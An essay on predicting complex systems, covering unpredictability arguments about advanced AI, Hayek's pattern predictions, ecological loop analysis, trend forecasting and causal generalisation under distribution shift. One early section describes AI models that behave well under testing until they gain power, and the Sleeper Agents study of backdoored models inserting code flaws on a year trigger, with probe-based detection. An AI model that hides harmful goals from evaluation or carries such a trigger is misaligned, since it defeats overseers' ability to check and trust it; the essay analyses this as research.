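Readers of Kuhn's shorter version raised two other objections. The first was that "unpredictable" does not imply "unsafe" unless somebody specifies which outcomes are safe and shows that they are rare. The second was that most people who work on alignment had given up hope of guarantees long ago, so the argument changed little. Kuhn replied that not knowing what a system will do is itself a reason for caution, and that anyone who had hoped to avoid the problem of prediction by giving systems good values should become more pessimistic. He added that he was not claiming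 that advanced AI would be destructive.

### Conditions that no test has covered

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a broader claim in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that safety testing cannot establish how a large language model will behave in conditions the tests did not include. A model could encounter an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can examine only a tiny share of them. In particular, no model has ever had power over humanity, so nobody has observed what one would do with it.

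Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until a certain date, when the model gains power over humanity, and then to lie. Every observation made before that date fits both rules equally well. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model has learned a harmful version of its goals until the model acts on it. He extends this conclusion to research on models' inner workings, because that evidence also comes from a limited set of cases.

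The logic is sound, but it applies beyond AI. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Likewise, all the records of the heated room fit both T = T_out + P/k and a rule that follows this formula until 2030 and then doubles the gap between T and T_out. If Arvan's argument showed that testing a model teaches us nothing about its future behaviour, it would show the same about testing a heater. It does show that the data alone never settle which rule a system will follow. People also rely on judgements about which rules are plausible, and Arvan's argument does not show that the two rules about lying are equally plausible.

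Arvan has a better argument, in which a model's behaviour changes when it has enough power instead of on a certain date. He points out that language models, unlike heaters, can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that they have deceived people. A model with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, because we would expect it from both safe and unsafe models.

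In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave this way. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which supports Arvan's warning about tests that happen not to include the trigger. But in a follow-up, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a simple calculation on such models' internal activity could almost perfectly distinguish the prompts on which they would misbehave from the rest. The calculation used general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and no examples of the trigger. Looking inside a model can thus provide evidence that its outward behaviour does not, as it did with Wentworth's gearbox. The researchers cautioned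 that they had put the behaviour there themselves, and that it might be harder to detect in a model that developed it in some other way.

Arvan thinks people should manage AI as they manage one another, with police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. His argument against testing counts equally against this proposal. A model that responds to deterrence only until it gains power would fit all the evidence gathered beforehand. Anyone who expects deterrence to work is relying on a judgement about which rules a model is likely to have learned, and a safety researcher can rely on the same kind of judgement.

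## The case for crude qualitative predictions

Most arguments that complex systems are unpredictable concern exact states, particular events or guarantees. They don't rule out weaker predictions. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek called these "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of a structure that will form but not its individual parts.

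Hayek's example is a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find these things out, so nobody can predict the result scientifically. But anyone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one the players are playing and what kinds of action to expect.

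Averages often don't help predict a system's behaviour either. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from statistics about its molecules because it hardly matters which molecule is where. Hayek thought markets were different because their behaviour depends on how the individual parts are connected. A price reflects facts scattered among huge numbers of buyers and sellers, and he mentions sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who said that only God could know the "mathematical price" of a good. Algebra can still describe how prices depend on one another when nobody knows the numbers to put in the equations.

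He applied this to unemployment, which he blamed on a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries where workers were employed. He couldn't say what wages would correct the mismatch, but he insisted the theory could turn out false, for instance if wages rose generally, the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. He thought economists had preferred a worse theory, which linked employment to total spending, because they had figures for both.

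But a prediction that gives no numbers can still depend on how large the effects are. Higher wages raise employers' costs, which discourages hiring, and they also raise workers' spending, which encourages it. Hayek's prediction holds only if the first effect is stronger. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* makes a related criticism. Hayek blamed the lack of precise predictions on missing data, but his own account of method implies that the theories may be too incomplete to give them even with all the data.

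### Directions from stability

In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Paul Samuelson showed how economists can sometimes work out the direction of a change's effect without numerical values. They compare a market's equilibrium before and after the change. Samuelson showed that the market's stability, its tendency to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, limits how the equilibrium can shift.

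Suppose that for every extra dollar on the hourly wage, employers in a town want 4,000 fewer hours of work a week, and workers offer s thousand more. A new factory then opens and wants 6,000 hours a week whatever the wage. If the wage changes by w dollars, the extra hours employers want must match the extra hours workers offer:

6 − 4w = sw, which gives w = 6 / (4 + s).

If s is 2, the wage rises by a dollar and people work 2,000 more hours. But some people respond to better pay by working less, so s can be negative. If s is −1, the wage rises by two dollars and people work 2,000 fewer hours. If s is −6, the formula implies that the new factory lowers the wage by three dollars.

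Stability rules out this last case. If s were −6 and the wage drifted a dollar above its balance, employers would want 4,000 fewer hours but workers would offer 6,000 fewer. Employers would then be short of labour and bid the wage up further, so it would not have stayed near its balance. If the wage has been steady, and if employers raise pay when they are short of workers, then 4 + s must be positive and the factory will push wages up. An economist can predict the rise without knowing either number, although she can't say whether people will work more hours or fewer.

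Samuelson doubted that economists could get far with signs alone in systems with many variables. Ecologists later put this to the test.

### Rabbits, foxes and fish

The ecologist Richard Levins developed *loop analysis* in the 1970s. Justus (2006) writes in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* that Levins thought biologists were too eager to imitate the precision of physics. The most detailed models of ecosystems needed more data than anyone could collect. But a naturalist usually knows which species eat which, and Levins wanted to find out how much follows from that. His method uses only the sign of each species' effect on itself and on every other species. Justus points out that it is equivalent to a method that economists such as Samuelson used to compare equilibria.

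Take a population of rabbits. They limit their own numbers by competing for grass and burrows, and foxes eat them. Suppose that the foxes do not limit one another, so only the supply of rabbits holds them back. A landowner then starts to put out feed, which adds a constant amount I to the rabbits' growth. Let n and p be the resulting changes in the numbers of rabbits and foxes once both have settled down. If the changes are small,

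I − an − bp = 0 and cn − dp = 0.

Here a is how strongly rabbits limit their own numbers, b is how much each fox harms the rabbits, c is how much each rabbit benefits the foxes, and d is how strongly foxes limit their own numbers. Nobody knows the values of a, b and c, but all three are positive, and d is zero.

When d is zero, the second equation becomes cn = 0, so n must be zero. The first equation then gives p = I/b. The landowner feeds the rabbits and gets more foxes but no more rabbits, because the number of foxes holds steady only when there are just enough rabbits for fox births to match fox deaths, and the feed doesn't change how many rabbits a fox needs. Someone who can see this without solving the equations passes de Regt's test of intelligibility.

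Now suppose that foxes also defend territories, so d is positive. The solution is

n = dI / (ad + bc) and p = cI / (ad + bc).

Every letter stands for a positive number, so both populations grow. The rabbits increase because quarrelling stops the foxes from turning all the extra rabbits into more foxes. If d is tiny, though, the increase in rabbits will be too small to notice.

In the 1920s the mathematician Vito Volterra used similar equations to explain a wartime change in Adriatic fish catches. At the port of Fiume, sharks, rays and other predators rose from about 12 per cent of the catch in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918, when the war had stopped much of the fishing, and fell back to 11 per cent by 1923. If predators do not limit themselves, the equations imply that less fishing leads to more predators and fewer prey, rather than more of both as one might expect, whatever the values of a,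 b and c. When fewer predators die in nets, it takes fewer prey to keep the predator population steady. Volterra knew the figures before he built his model, so they are weaker evidence for it than a successful forecast would be.

A third species can make a direction impossible to determine. Suppose that small fish eat shrimp, and that large fish eat both. If someone adds large fish to the lake, they will eat some of the shrimp, but they will also eat small fish that would have eaten shrimp. Let a, b, c and d have the same meanings as before, with shrimp in place of rabbits and small fish in place of foxes. Let e be the harm each large fish does to the shrimp and f the harm it does to the small fish. If the number of large fish rises by t, the number of shrimp changes by

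t × (bf − de) / (ad + bc).

The term bf stands for the indirect route through the small fish, and de for the direct one. If the small fish limit themselves, both terms are positive, so an ecologist cannot tell from their signs which is larger. If the small fish do not limit themselves, d is zero and the shrimp increase, provided the small fish survive. With more large fish hunting them, the small fish can keep up their numbers only if each has more shrimp to eat.

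The formula also shows why d affects the direct route's contribution. In loop analysis, each route's contribution depends on the links along it and on how the species outside it limit themselves and one another. Even when the overall direction is ambiguous, an ecologist learns which strengths to compare. In this lake, she should find out whether the small fish compete strongly with one another before she spends money on counting shrimp.

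### How quickly directions become ambiguous

Larger networks have many more routes. If every species affects itself and every other, the response of one species to another is the sum of (S − 1)! contributions, where S is the number of species. There are 2 contributions for three species, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. Real food webs have fewer links, but an ecologist still has to add up many positive and negative terms of unknown size.

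Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, found a way to tell which predicted directions of change are still worth trusting. They count the positive and negative contributions to each prediction, take the difference and divide it by the total. Two contributions of one sign and one of the other give a score of 0.33, and six and one give 0.71. In a five-part model of plankton, eight of the 25 possible predictions scored 1 because nothing opposed them, while five scored 0.

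They then took 18 models with five or ten variables and filled in the strengths at random, thousands of times for each model. When a prediction scored above 0.5, its direction was usually right more than 90 per cent of the time. Below 0.5, reliability fell quickly. By this standard, predictions for some real food webs appear very unreliable. In a model of Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, every prediction scored below 0.31, and the average was 0.10.

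In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (2011), Novak, Wootton and colleagues tested how fast the ambiguity grows. They found that about 25 interactions between pairs of species were enough to make most predictions unreliable unless ecologists had very good estimates of the interactions' strengths. The paper's supplement, *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis* (2011), gives results for 17 real food webs. The signs of the interactions alone gave the right direction 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and in ten of the webs they did no better than a coin toss.

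Accuracy depended on more than the size of the web. The best result came from Canton Creek, a New Zealand stream with 102 groups of species and 696 links, while a much more densely connected desert web with 29 groups and 243 links scored 50 per cent. When the researchers used rough estimates of the strengths of the links, the most accurate best runs came from webs in which many species had links to only one or two others.

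The researchers tested the predictions in both studies against simulated strengths, not against the effects of disturbing a real lake or desert. So the results show how often a direction follows from a correct diagram of who affects whom. Predictions in the field may be less accurate, because ecologists can get the diagram wrong.

Novak and colleagues also found that even poor estimates of interaction strengths gave better predictions on average than signs alone. Levins often stopped at signs, and this result counts against doing so. Someone who knows that foxes eat rabbits usually has some idea whether they eat many or few, and she has no reason to ignore it. She should focus on measuring the strongest interactions, since measuring only the weakest ones accurately helped very little. A later study, *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, likewise found that ecologists do not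 need to measure every part of a food web equally well.

Justus defends qualitative models on different grounds: modellers who want numbers often have to assume things that are false, such as that a change in one species affects all the others instantly. Recording only that foxes harm rabbits is less informative but true. However, Justus admits that loop analysis makes strong assumptions of its own. It treats every effect as proportional to its cause, which is accurate only for very small disturbances, and few droughts or chemical spills are that small. It also requires the system to start at a stable balance and settle at another.

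### Trends and their causes

Ecologists at least know roughly which species affect which, but people who forecast technology often have only a trend and some idea of what drives it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in 2008 about what to do in this situation.

Hanson preferred to start from the historical record. The world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for long periods and then jumped to a much faster one, as it did with farming and again with industry, and he used these earlier jumps to estimate what the next might look like. When he suggested checking Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised. He thought his theory was strong enough to predict that something should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve.

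Forecasters call a prediction from the record of similar cases an "outside view", and a prediction from the workings of the case at hand an "inside view". Yudkowsky defended what he called the *weak inside view*, which uses causes to reach only loose, qualitative conclusions. He did not object to someone in 2008 extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, to 2015. But the trend depended on engineers who think at human speed. If machines that thought a million times faster took over chip design, he saw no reason to expect the same doubling time. He concluded only that progress should be faster, without saying how fast or whether it would still be exponential.

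In the same way, insulating the heated room ruined the record-keeper's 20-degree rule, but not the prediction that the room would be warmer.

A commenter objected that engineers already designed each generation of chips with more computing power than the last, but the doubling time had not shrunk. He said that each generation's problems were harder, and that people who had bet against the trend in either direction had usually lost. Yudkowsky replied that ten years at a million times human speed would be ten million years of thought, while the old trend would make chips only a hundred times faster. Neither persuaded the other, and both said they knew no systematic way to settle the question.

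The objection is that a second effect pushes the other way, as with the small fish in the lake. Yudkowsky replies that a factor of a million is big enough to overwhelm that effect, which is what he meant by requiring the support for a conclusion to be "lopsided". He was probably right about the direction, but how much progress would speed up depends on what else takes time. If each two-year generation consisted of a year of design and a year of building and testing factories, designers who thought infinitely fast would only cut it to one year. Someone preparing for the change would want to know whether progress would become twice as fast or a thousand times as fast.

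Hanson was also less confident in his trend than the argument made him seem. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth rates did not continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

Another commenter complained that predictions without dates cannot be refuted. Someone who predicts that people will one day upload their minds to computers can say, if nobody has done so by 2060, that it just hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky answered that he could not give a date he did not have. A third commenter pointed out that people have to act on some expectation anyway, since someone who expects a dangerous machine next year should behave very differently from someone who expects it in 2100.

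The complaint applies more to "machines will one day design chips" than to "if machines that think much faster design chips, progress will speed up". The conditional claim needs no date because it can be proven false soon after its condition is met. But nobody can test it directly until then, and by that point it may be too late to prepare.

Yudkowsky said he would be interested to know which had usually been right when a trend and a lopsided argument about causes disagreed, but he could not think of a historical case. A bet made in 1980 comes close. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted price of $1,000 worth of five metals would rise over ten years. Ehrlich reasoned that a growing population would use up limited supplies. Simon pointed to a long record of falling prices, but he also made a causal argument, that scarcity leads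 people to find new deposits and substitutes. By 1990 that price had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich paid.

The bet is only a partial test of Yudkowsky's view, because the population had been growing for centuries and the causes of that growth had not suddenly changed. But it does show that someone who underestimates the response to a strong effect can easily mistake the situation for a lopsided case.

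### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's comparison of Garry Kasparov with a weak chess player shows that a spectator can predict a kind of outcome without predicting the moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point with the chess program Stockfish 17. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves, since that would require playing at least as well as it does, but she can easily predict that it will beat her.

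The page explains that this is consistent, even though the moves determine the result, because she knows the rules but cannot work out everything that follows from them. When Stockfish makes a move that surprises her, she concludes that the move is probably better than she had thought, not that Stockfish is more likely to lose.

The prediction of victory is also useful, unlike the exact but almost uninformative forecasts that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for some automata. But it relies on several assumptions.

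Predicting that Stockfish will win assumes that it is trying to win. If somebody secretly reversed its scoring so that it looked for the worst move, its skill would make it more likely to lose quickly. People can check Stockfish's goal by reading the program, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can do this for the systems that worry them most.

The prediction that Stockfish will beat a club player relies on a record of past games. Under the rating system that chess players use, someone rated 400 points below her opponent should score about one point in every 11 games, and Stockfish is rated more than 1,000 points above any ordinary club player. A person who knew nothing about chess could predict the winner from the ratings, so the prediction does not by itself show that anyone understands why Stockfish wins. For a new kind of machine in a new setting, there would be no ratings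 to consult.

Understanding a system helps people predict what it will do when conditions change. Someone who knows that the chess engine Stockfish searches through possible continuations for good positions can predict that it would still beat a beginner if it started without a knight, or with its back-row pieces in a different order. She could also predict that it would not win with only a king, since a king alone can't deliver checkmate.

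Predictions based on a system's strong record and known goal can still be wrong. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. The rules and KataGo's goal were the same as before, and only its opponent had changed. Anyone who had predicted from KataGo's ratings that it would win would nearly always have been wrong.

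### When a correct direction is good evidence

A prediction such as "more foxes" or "higher prices" can be right by luck. Katherine Kiel and colleagues (2010) calculated that if Ehrlich and Simon had made the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of the time. Simon's victory is therefore weak evidence of which of them understood commodity prices better.

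The psychologist Paul Meehl made a general objection to directional predictions in a 1967 paper comparing psychology with physics. Psychologists typically predict that one group will score higher than another, or that two traits will go together, and then test whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. Meehl thought that in psychology almost no difference is exactly zero. He cited a survey of 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors covering 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religion, club membership and interest in woodworking. About 91 per cent of the pairs of variables showed a statistically significant association.

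If almost everything is related to everything else, a worthless theory that predicts a direction will be right about half the time. A larger sample makes the difference more likely to be statistically significant, so better research makes the test easier to pass. When a physicist predicts a particular value, more precise measurements make the test harder, because a wrong theory is less likely to fit them.

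Pattern predictions can be false, as Hayek said, but on Meehl's argument being falsifiable is a low standard. A prediction is *risky* if it would probably fail if the theory were wrong. Suppose that a good theory gets 90 per cent of directions right and a worthless one gets 50 per cent. One success then multiplies the odds in favour of the good theory by 90/50, or 1.8. For loop analysis of the food web in Chesapeake Bay, which got 56 per cent of directions right from signs alone, one success would multiply the odds by only 1.12.

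Predicting several directions of change together makes a stronger test. Ten successes at a factor of 1.8 each would multiply the odds by about 357 if they were independent. In a food web they seldom are, because one mistaken link can spoil many predictions at once. Predicting an order can also be risky, since someone guessing how five treatments will rank has one chance in 120 of being right.

Predicting only the direction of a change can also be risky if other people have good reason to expect the opposite. Few people would guess that less fishing means fewer prey fish, so a theory would deserve a good deal of credit for correctly predicting it. The prediction that Stockfish will win is almost certain to be right, but it is a poor test of any theory about how Stockfish works, because everyone who has seen the ratings makes the same prediction.

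The rabbits and foxes offer an even stricter test. If the foxes do not limit themselves, the landowner's feed should leave the number of rabbits unchanged. This prediction comes from signs alone, but it specifies a value, zero change, and a careful count could easily prove it wrong. If the count found more rabbits, though, an ecologist could save her theory by saying that the foxes must defend territories after all, in which case both populations should rise. Her prediction is risky only if she says beforehand whether the foxes defend territories, just as people who forecast the results of experiments have to do so before the experiments are run.

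## How a predictive model should generalise across conditions

Someone who predicts only that insulation will make a room warmer can ignore most changes in the numbers, but many people who build statistical models need to predict the numbers themselves. A hospital wants to know how likely a patient is to die, and a central bank wants to know how many people will be unemployed next year. Modellers fit a model to data from one set of conditions, use it in another and hope it still works.

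Researchers disagree about whether they can expect a model to generalise across conditions without knowing the mechanism. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that machine-learning models are brittle when conditions change because they map inputs to outputs instead of representing the reusable mechanisms behind the data. They therefore propose a different kind of model. But black-box models have often beaten causal ones when researchers tested both on new places or groups of people. Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of change as the same.

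### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a model's inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, and Y the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has flu.

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. The cold spell in the heated room was an example, since the 20-degree gap stayed the same. A model can fail even under this mild kind of shift if it fits the wrong kind of curve. Fitting a straight line to y = x² for x between 0 and 1 gives y = x − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. At x = 3, the line gives 2.8 instead of 9.

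In a *label shift*, the outcome rates change but P(X | Y), the probability of the inputs given the outcome, stays the same. Suppose 90 per cent of patients with flu have a fever, and so do 10 per cent of patients without it. In a winter week when half of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 90 per cent chance of having flu. In summer, when one patient in 100 has flu, the chance falls to one in 12, because most fevers come from other illnesses. A model fitted in winter will greatly overdiagnose flu in summer, but a doctor who knows the new rate can correct its predictions with Bayes' theorem.

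In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. P(Y | X) also changed in the flu example, but a single number was enough to correct the model. When the owner insulates the heated room, the old log lacks the information needed to predict the new gap.

Knowing which variable causes the other helps predict which relation between them will stay the same when conditions change. The weather affects the temperature indoors, so the relation between them can stay the same when the weather changes. Flu causes fever, so the share of flu patients with a fever can stay the same when flu becomes rarer.

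### When people respond to a policy

Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic models was about a concept shift that governments had helped to cause. A. W. Phillips had found in almost a century of British records that wages rose fastest when unemployment was low. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting higher inflation. *Gears vs Behavior* quotes Lucas, who thought this conclusion was an old and obvious fallacy that had recently become central to economic policy.

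The fallacy is to ignore what people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the percentage of people out of work is

U = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

When prices rise faster than firms expected, they mistake the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and hire more workers. In a country where inflation has varied around 2 per cent for decades, everyone expects that rate. An economist fits a line to the records and gets U = 7 − 0.5 × inflation, where U is the unemployment rate, and the line matches the data perfectly. She tells the government that 6 per cent inflation will bring unemployment down to 4 per cent, and at first it does. Then people come to expect 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment goes back up to 6 per cent. If they later expect 8 per cent inflation and get 6, unemployment rises to 7 per cent, and the country has high inflation and high unemployment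 together.

Many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together in the 1970s. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already predicted, from simple models of how people form expectations and make decisions, that the historical trade-off between the two would break down if people came to expect inflation. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism helps, because they made the prediction beforehand and against the historical pattern. It is not conclusive, since oil prices also rose sharply in 1973, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway.

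Lucas concluded more generally that an equation fitted to people's past behaviour partly reflects the policies they were used to, so a new policy can change the equation. He wanted economists to model what people want and what constrains them, and to work out from this how they would respond. Such a model can still be wrong about what people want. Economists also can't tell from the critique how much a particular equation will change, and the old one may still predict well enough after a small change in policy.

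Comparing countries could also reveal the problem. In 1973 Lucas compared 18 countries and found that in Argentina and Paraguay, where total spending was very unstable, an unexpected rise in spending mostly raised prices and had little effect on output. An economist with records from only one stable country could not have seen this.

### A cause and a symptom

A small example shows how much a predictor can gain from an unstable relation, and how much it can lose. Let X₁ be the dose of a virus that a patient has received, Y the severity of her illness and X₂ her reading on a blood test, all measured as differences from the average. Suppose that

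Y = X₁ + e and X₂ = kY + u,

where e stands for other influences on the illness and u for error in the test. X₁ and e each have variance 1, u has variance 0.25, and all three are independent. The number k is how strongly the test responds to the illness, and it equals 1 in the hospital that supplies the data.

The dose gives an estimate of severity with an average squared error of 1, and the test gives one with an error of 0.25. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error, so the test gets four times as much weight as the dose. This gives 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, which has an error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

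Another hospital uses a test with a different k. If nobody adjusts the predictor, its error there is

0.64(1 − k)² + (1 − 0.8k)² + 0.16.

| k in the new hospital | Error of 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | Error using the dose alone | Error of the best predictor for someone who knows k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| about 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 | 0.20 |

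With a slightly different test, the predictor that uses both inputs is still four times as accurate as the one that uses only the cause. The two are equally accurate when k falls to about a third. If the new test's scale runs backwards, so that k is −1, the predictor with both inputs is far less accurate than the other. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a similar reversal in a hypothetical study of lung cancer. A non-causal model had lower error on data like the data it was fitted to, but a causally constrained model did better when the relations among the inputs changed.

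The last column shows that knowing the mechanism is more useful than knowing only which input is the cause. Someone who knows only that the dose is a cause can predict safely by ignoring the test, but this increases their error in the original hospital by 0.8. If they also understand the test and learn that its scale is now reversed, they can change the formula to 0.2X₁ − 0.8X₂ and predict as accurately as before.

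Relying on the cause isn't always safe either. Suppose the test stays the same but a vaccine stops the dose from having any effect, so that Y = e. The error from using the dose alone rises to 2, which is worse than guessing that every patient is average. The error from using 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ is 0.24, because the test still reflects how ill the patient is.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

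Modellers often don't know which inputs are causes, but they may have data from several settings. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method for this case called *invariant causal prediction*, a statistical counterpart to Woodward's idea that an explanatory relation keeps holding under interventions. The method tests every possible set of inputs to see whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all settings. It then keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

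Suppose that hospital A is the original one. In hospital B, k is 0.5 and doses vary more, with a variance of 4.

| Inputs | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the average, with error 2 | the average, with error 5 | no |
| Dose | X₁, with error 1 | X₁, with error 1 | yes |
| Test | 0.89X₂ | 1.67X₂ | no |
| Both | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | 0.5X₁ + X₂ | no |

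Only the dose passes, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. If the hospitals differed only in k, however, severity would vary equally in both, and the empty set would pass too. Because the empty set contains no inputs, the method would then return none. The method is designed to avoid naming false causes, so it often names no causes at all. It also assumes that nothing has directly changed the outcome's mechanism, an assumption the vaccine violated.

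Twenty inputs already give about a million sets to test, and for photographs, whose inputs are pixels, testing them all is infeasible. Photographs also contain many relations that may not hold under other conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns from pictures of cows on pasture and camels on sand, then identifies any animal on green grass as a cow.

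*Invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features instead of choosing among existing inputs. It looks for features for which the same final predictor is best in every setting. The practical version multiplies a model's predictions f by a number w and asks whether changing w from 1 would reduce the error. Training minimises

the sum over settings of R(f) + λ × (dR(wf)/dw at w = 1)²,

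where R is the error in a setting and λ sets how heavily to penalise predictions that could be improved in this way. Suppose that hospital B now has the same variation in doses as A, but k is still 0.5. The predictor 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ is already best in A, but multiplying it by 1.47 would improve it in B, so it incurs a penalty. The dose alone incurs none, since its best multiplier is 1 in both hospitals.

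The predictor −0.5X₁ + X₂ also incurs no penalty. Its errors are 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, which average 1, the same as for the dose, so the method does not favour the cause. With slightly more patients from A, it would select the wrong predictor. In a third hospital where k is −1, that predictor's error is 10.5, compared with 5.36 for 0.4X₁ + 0.8X₂, which ordinary training on A and B would give. Adding data from a hospital with any other value of k would expose the mistake, but many things can vary in photographs, and researchers seldom have data from enough settings to cover them.

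Results on images are consistent with this. A standard test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour predicts the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. *OoD-Bench* (2021) reports that invariant risk minimisation did best of the methods compared on coloured digits, but did not beat ordinary training on photographs of faces or on images of animals and vehicles in different surroundings. It also cites a theoretical result that the method does no better than ordinary training unless the new data are sufficiently similar to the old, so it offers no advantage in many of the cases where people would most want one.

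Invariant risk minimisation can fail even on coloured digits. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), colour matched the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time in the two training settings, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. Ordinary training got 27 per cent of the test digits right, and invariant risk minimisation did worse. The paper attributes this to enforcing an invariance that suits a different causal structure, since here the digit determines the colour. Its own method first tries to infer the structure from the data. It got 45 per cent right, which is a large improvement but still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes.

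### Carrying a result to another population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim asked what a researcher can conclude about a new population if she knows something about the causes and about where the populations differ. They called this problem *transportability*.

Suppose that a trial in one city finds that a drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.30 among young patients and by 0.10 among old ones. In that city 80 per cent of patients are young, so the average benefit is

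0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26.

In a second city only 20 per cent are young. If age is the only relevant difference, the average benefit there is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

A doctor who simply carried over the first city's average would expect almost twice the true benefit. The general formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

Here do(x) means that someone intervenes to set the treatment to x, z is the patient's age group, and the asterisk marks the new population. The researcher takes the effect within each age group from the trial and the share of each group from a census of the second city. Subtracting the result without the drug from the result with it gives the average benefit.

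The formula is correct only if the effect within each age group is the same in both cities. It would fail if old people in the second city took another medicine that blocked the drug. Choosing the wrong z can also create an error where there was none. Suppose two cities have the same mix of ages but more people dye their hair in one. A researcher who used grey hair as a stand-in for age would adjust for a difference that doesn't change the drug's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw a causal diagram, mark where the populations may differ and apply rules that show whether a result carries over and which formula to use.

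Someone can apply these rules without knowing how the drug works, because the trial measures only the drug's effect. But she has to know that no difference between the cities other than age affects the drug's benefit. Predicting correctly under changed conditions can therefore require some causal knowledge without requiring detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

### Whether robust agents must know the causes

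Transportability theory shows how a researcher can use causal knowledge, but it does not show that a machine needs such knowledge to adapt. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The agent in the theorem observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. Its *regret* is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero after every shift in the set, an observer can use its decisions to work out the causes of everything that affects the score, and all the probabilities involved. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximation, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

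An agent's bets can reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose that 80 per cent of treated patients recover, and that the agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether a patient will. If told that doctors will treat the patient, the agent bets on recovery, which reveals only that the chance is above a half. An observer then announces that, with probability q, something will prevent recovery whatever the doctors do. The chance of recovery is now 0.8 × (1 − q), so the agent should switch its bet when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the original chance as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If 60 per cent of untreated patients recover, the agent should switch at about 0.17 for them. The difference between the two switching points shows that treatment affects recovery. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains how the argument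 extends to the rest of the environment. The agent has to know what affects its score, then what affects those things, and so on.

The proof rests on several assumptions.

1. The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the world that determine its score, just as a bet on recovery does not affect the patient.
2. Some shift would change which decision is best.
3. The agent does well after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it.
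4. Somebody tells the agent which shift has occurred.
5. The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example where a variable changes how much the score varies but not its average.

The fourth assumption does not weaken the conclusion, because an agent that copes without being told about a shift could also cope if told. The third is extremely demanding. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must make good decisions without trying things out first. Doctors manage this for some treatments, but nobody manages it for every possible change. The theorem implies that a model without causal knowledge will do badly under *some* shift in this huge set, but not necessarily in the next hospital.

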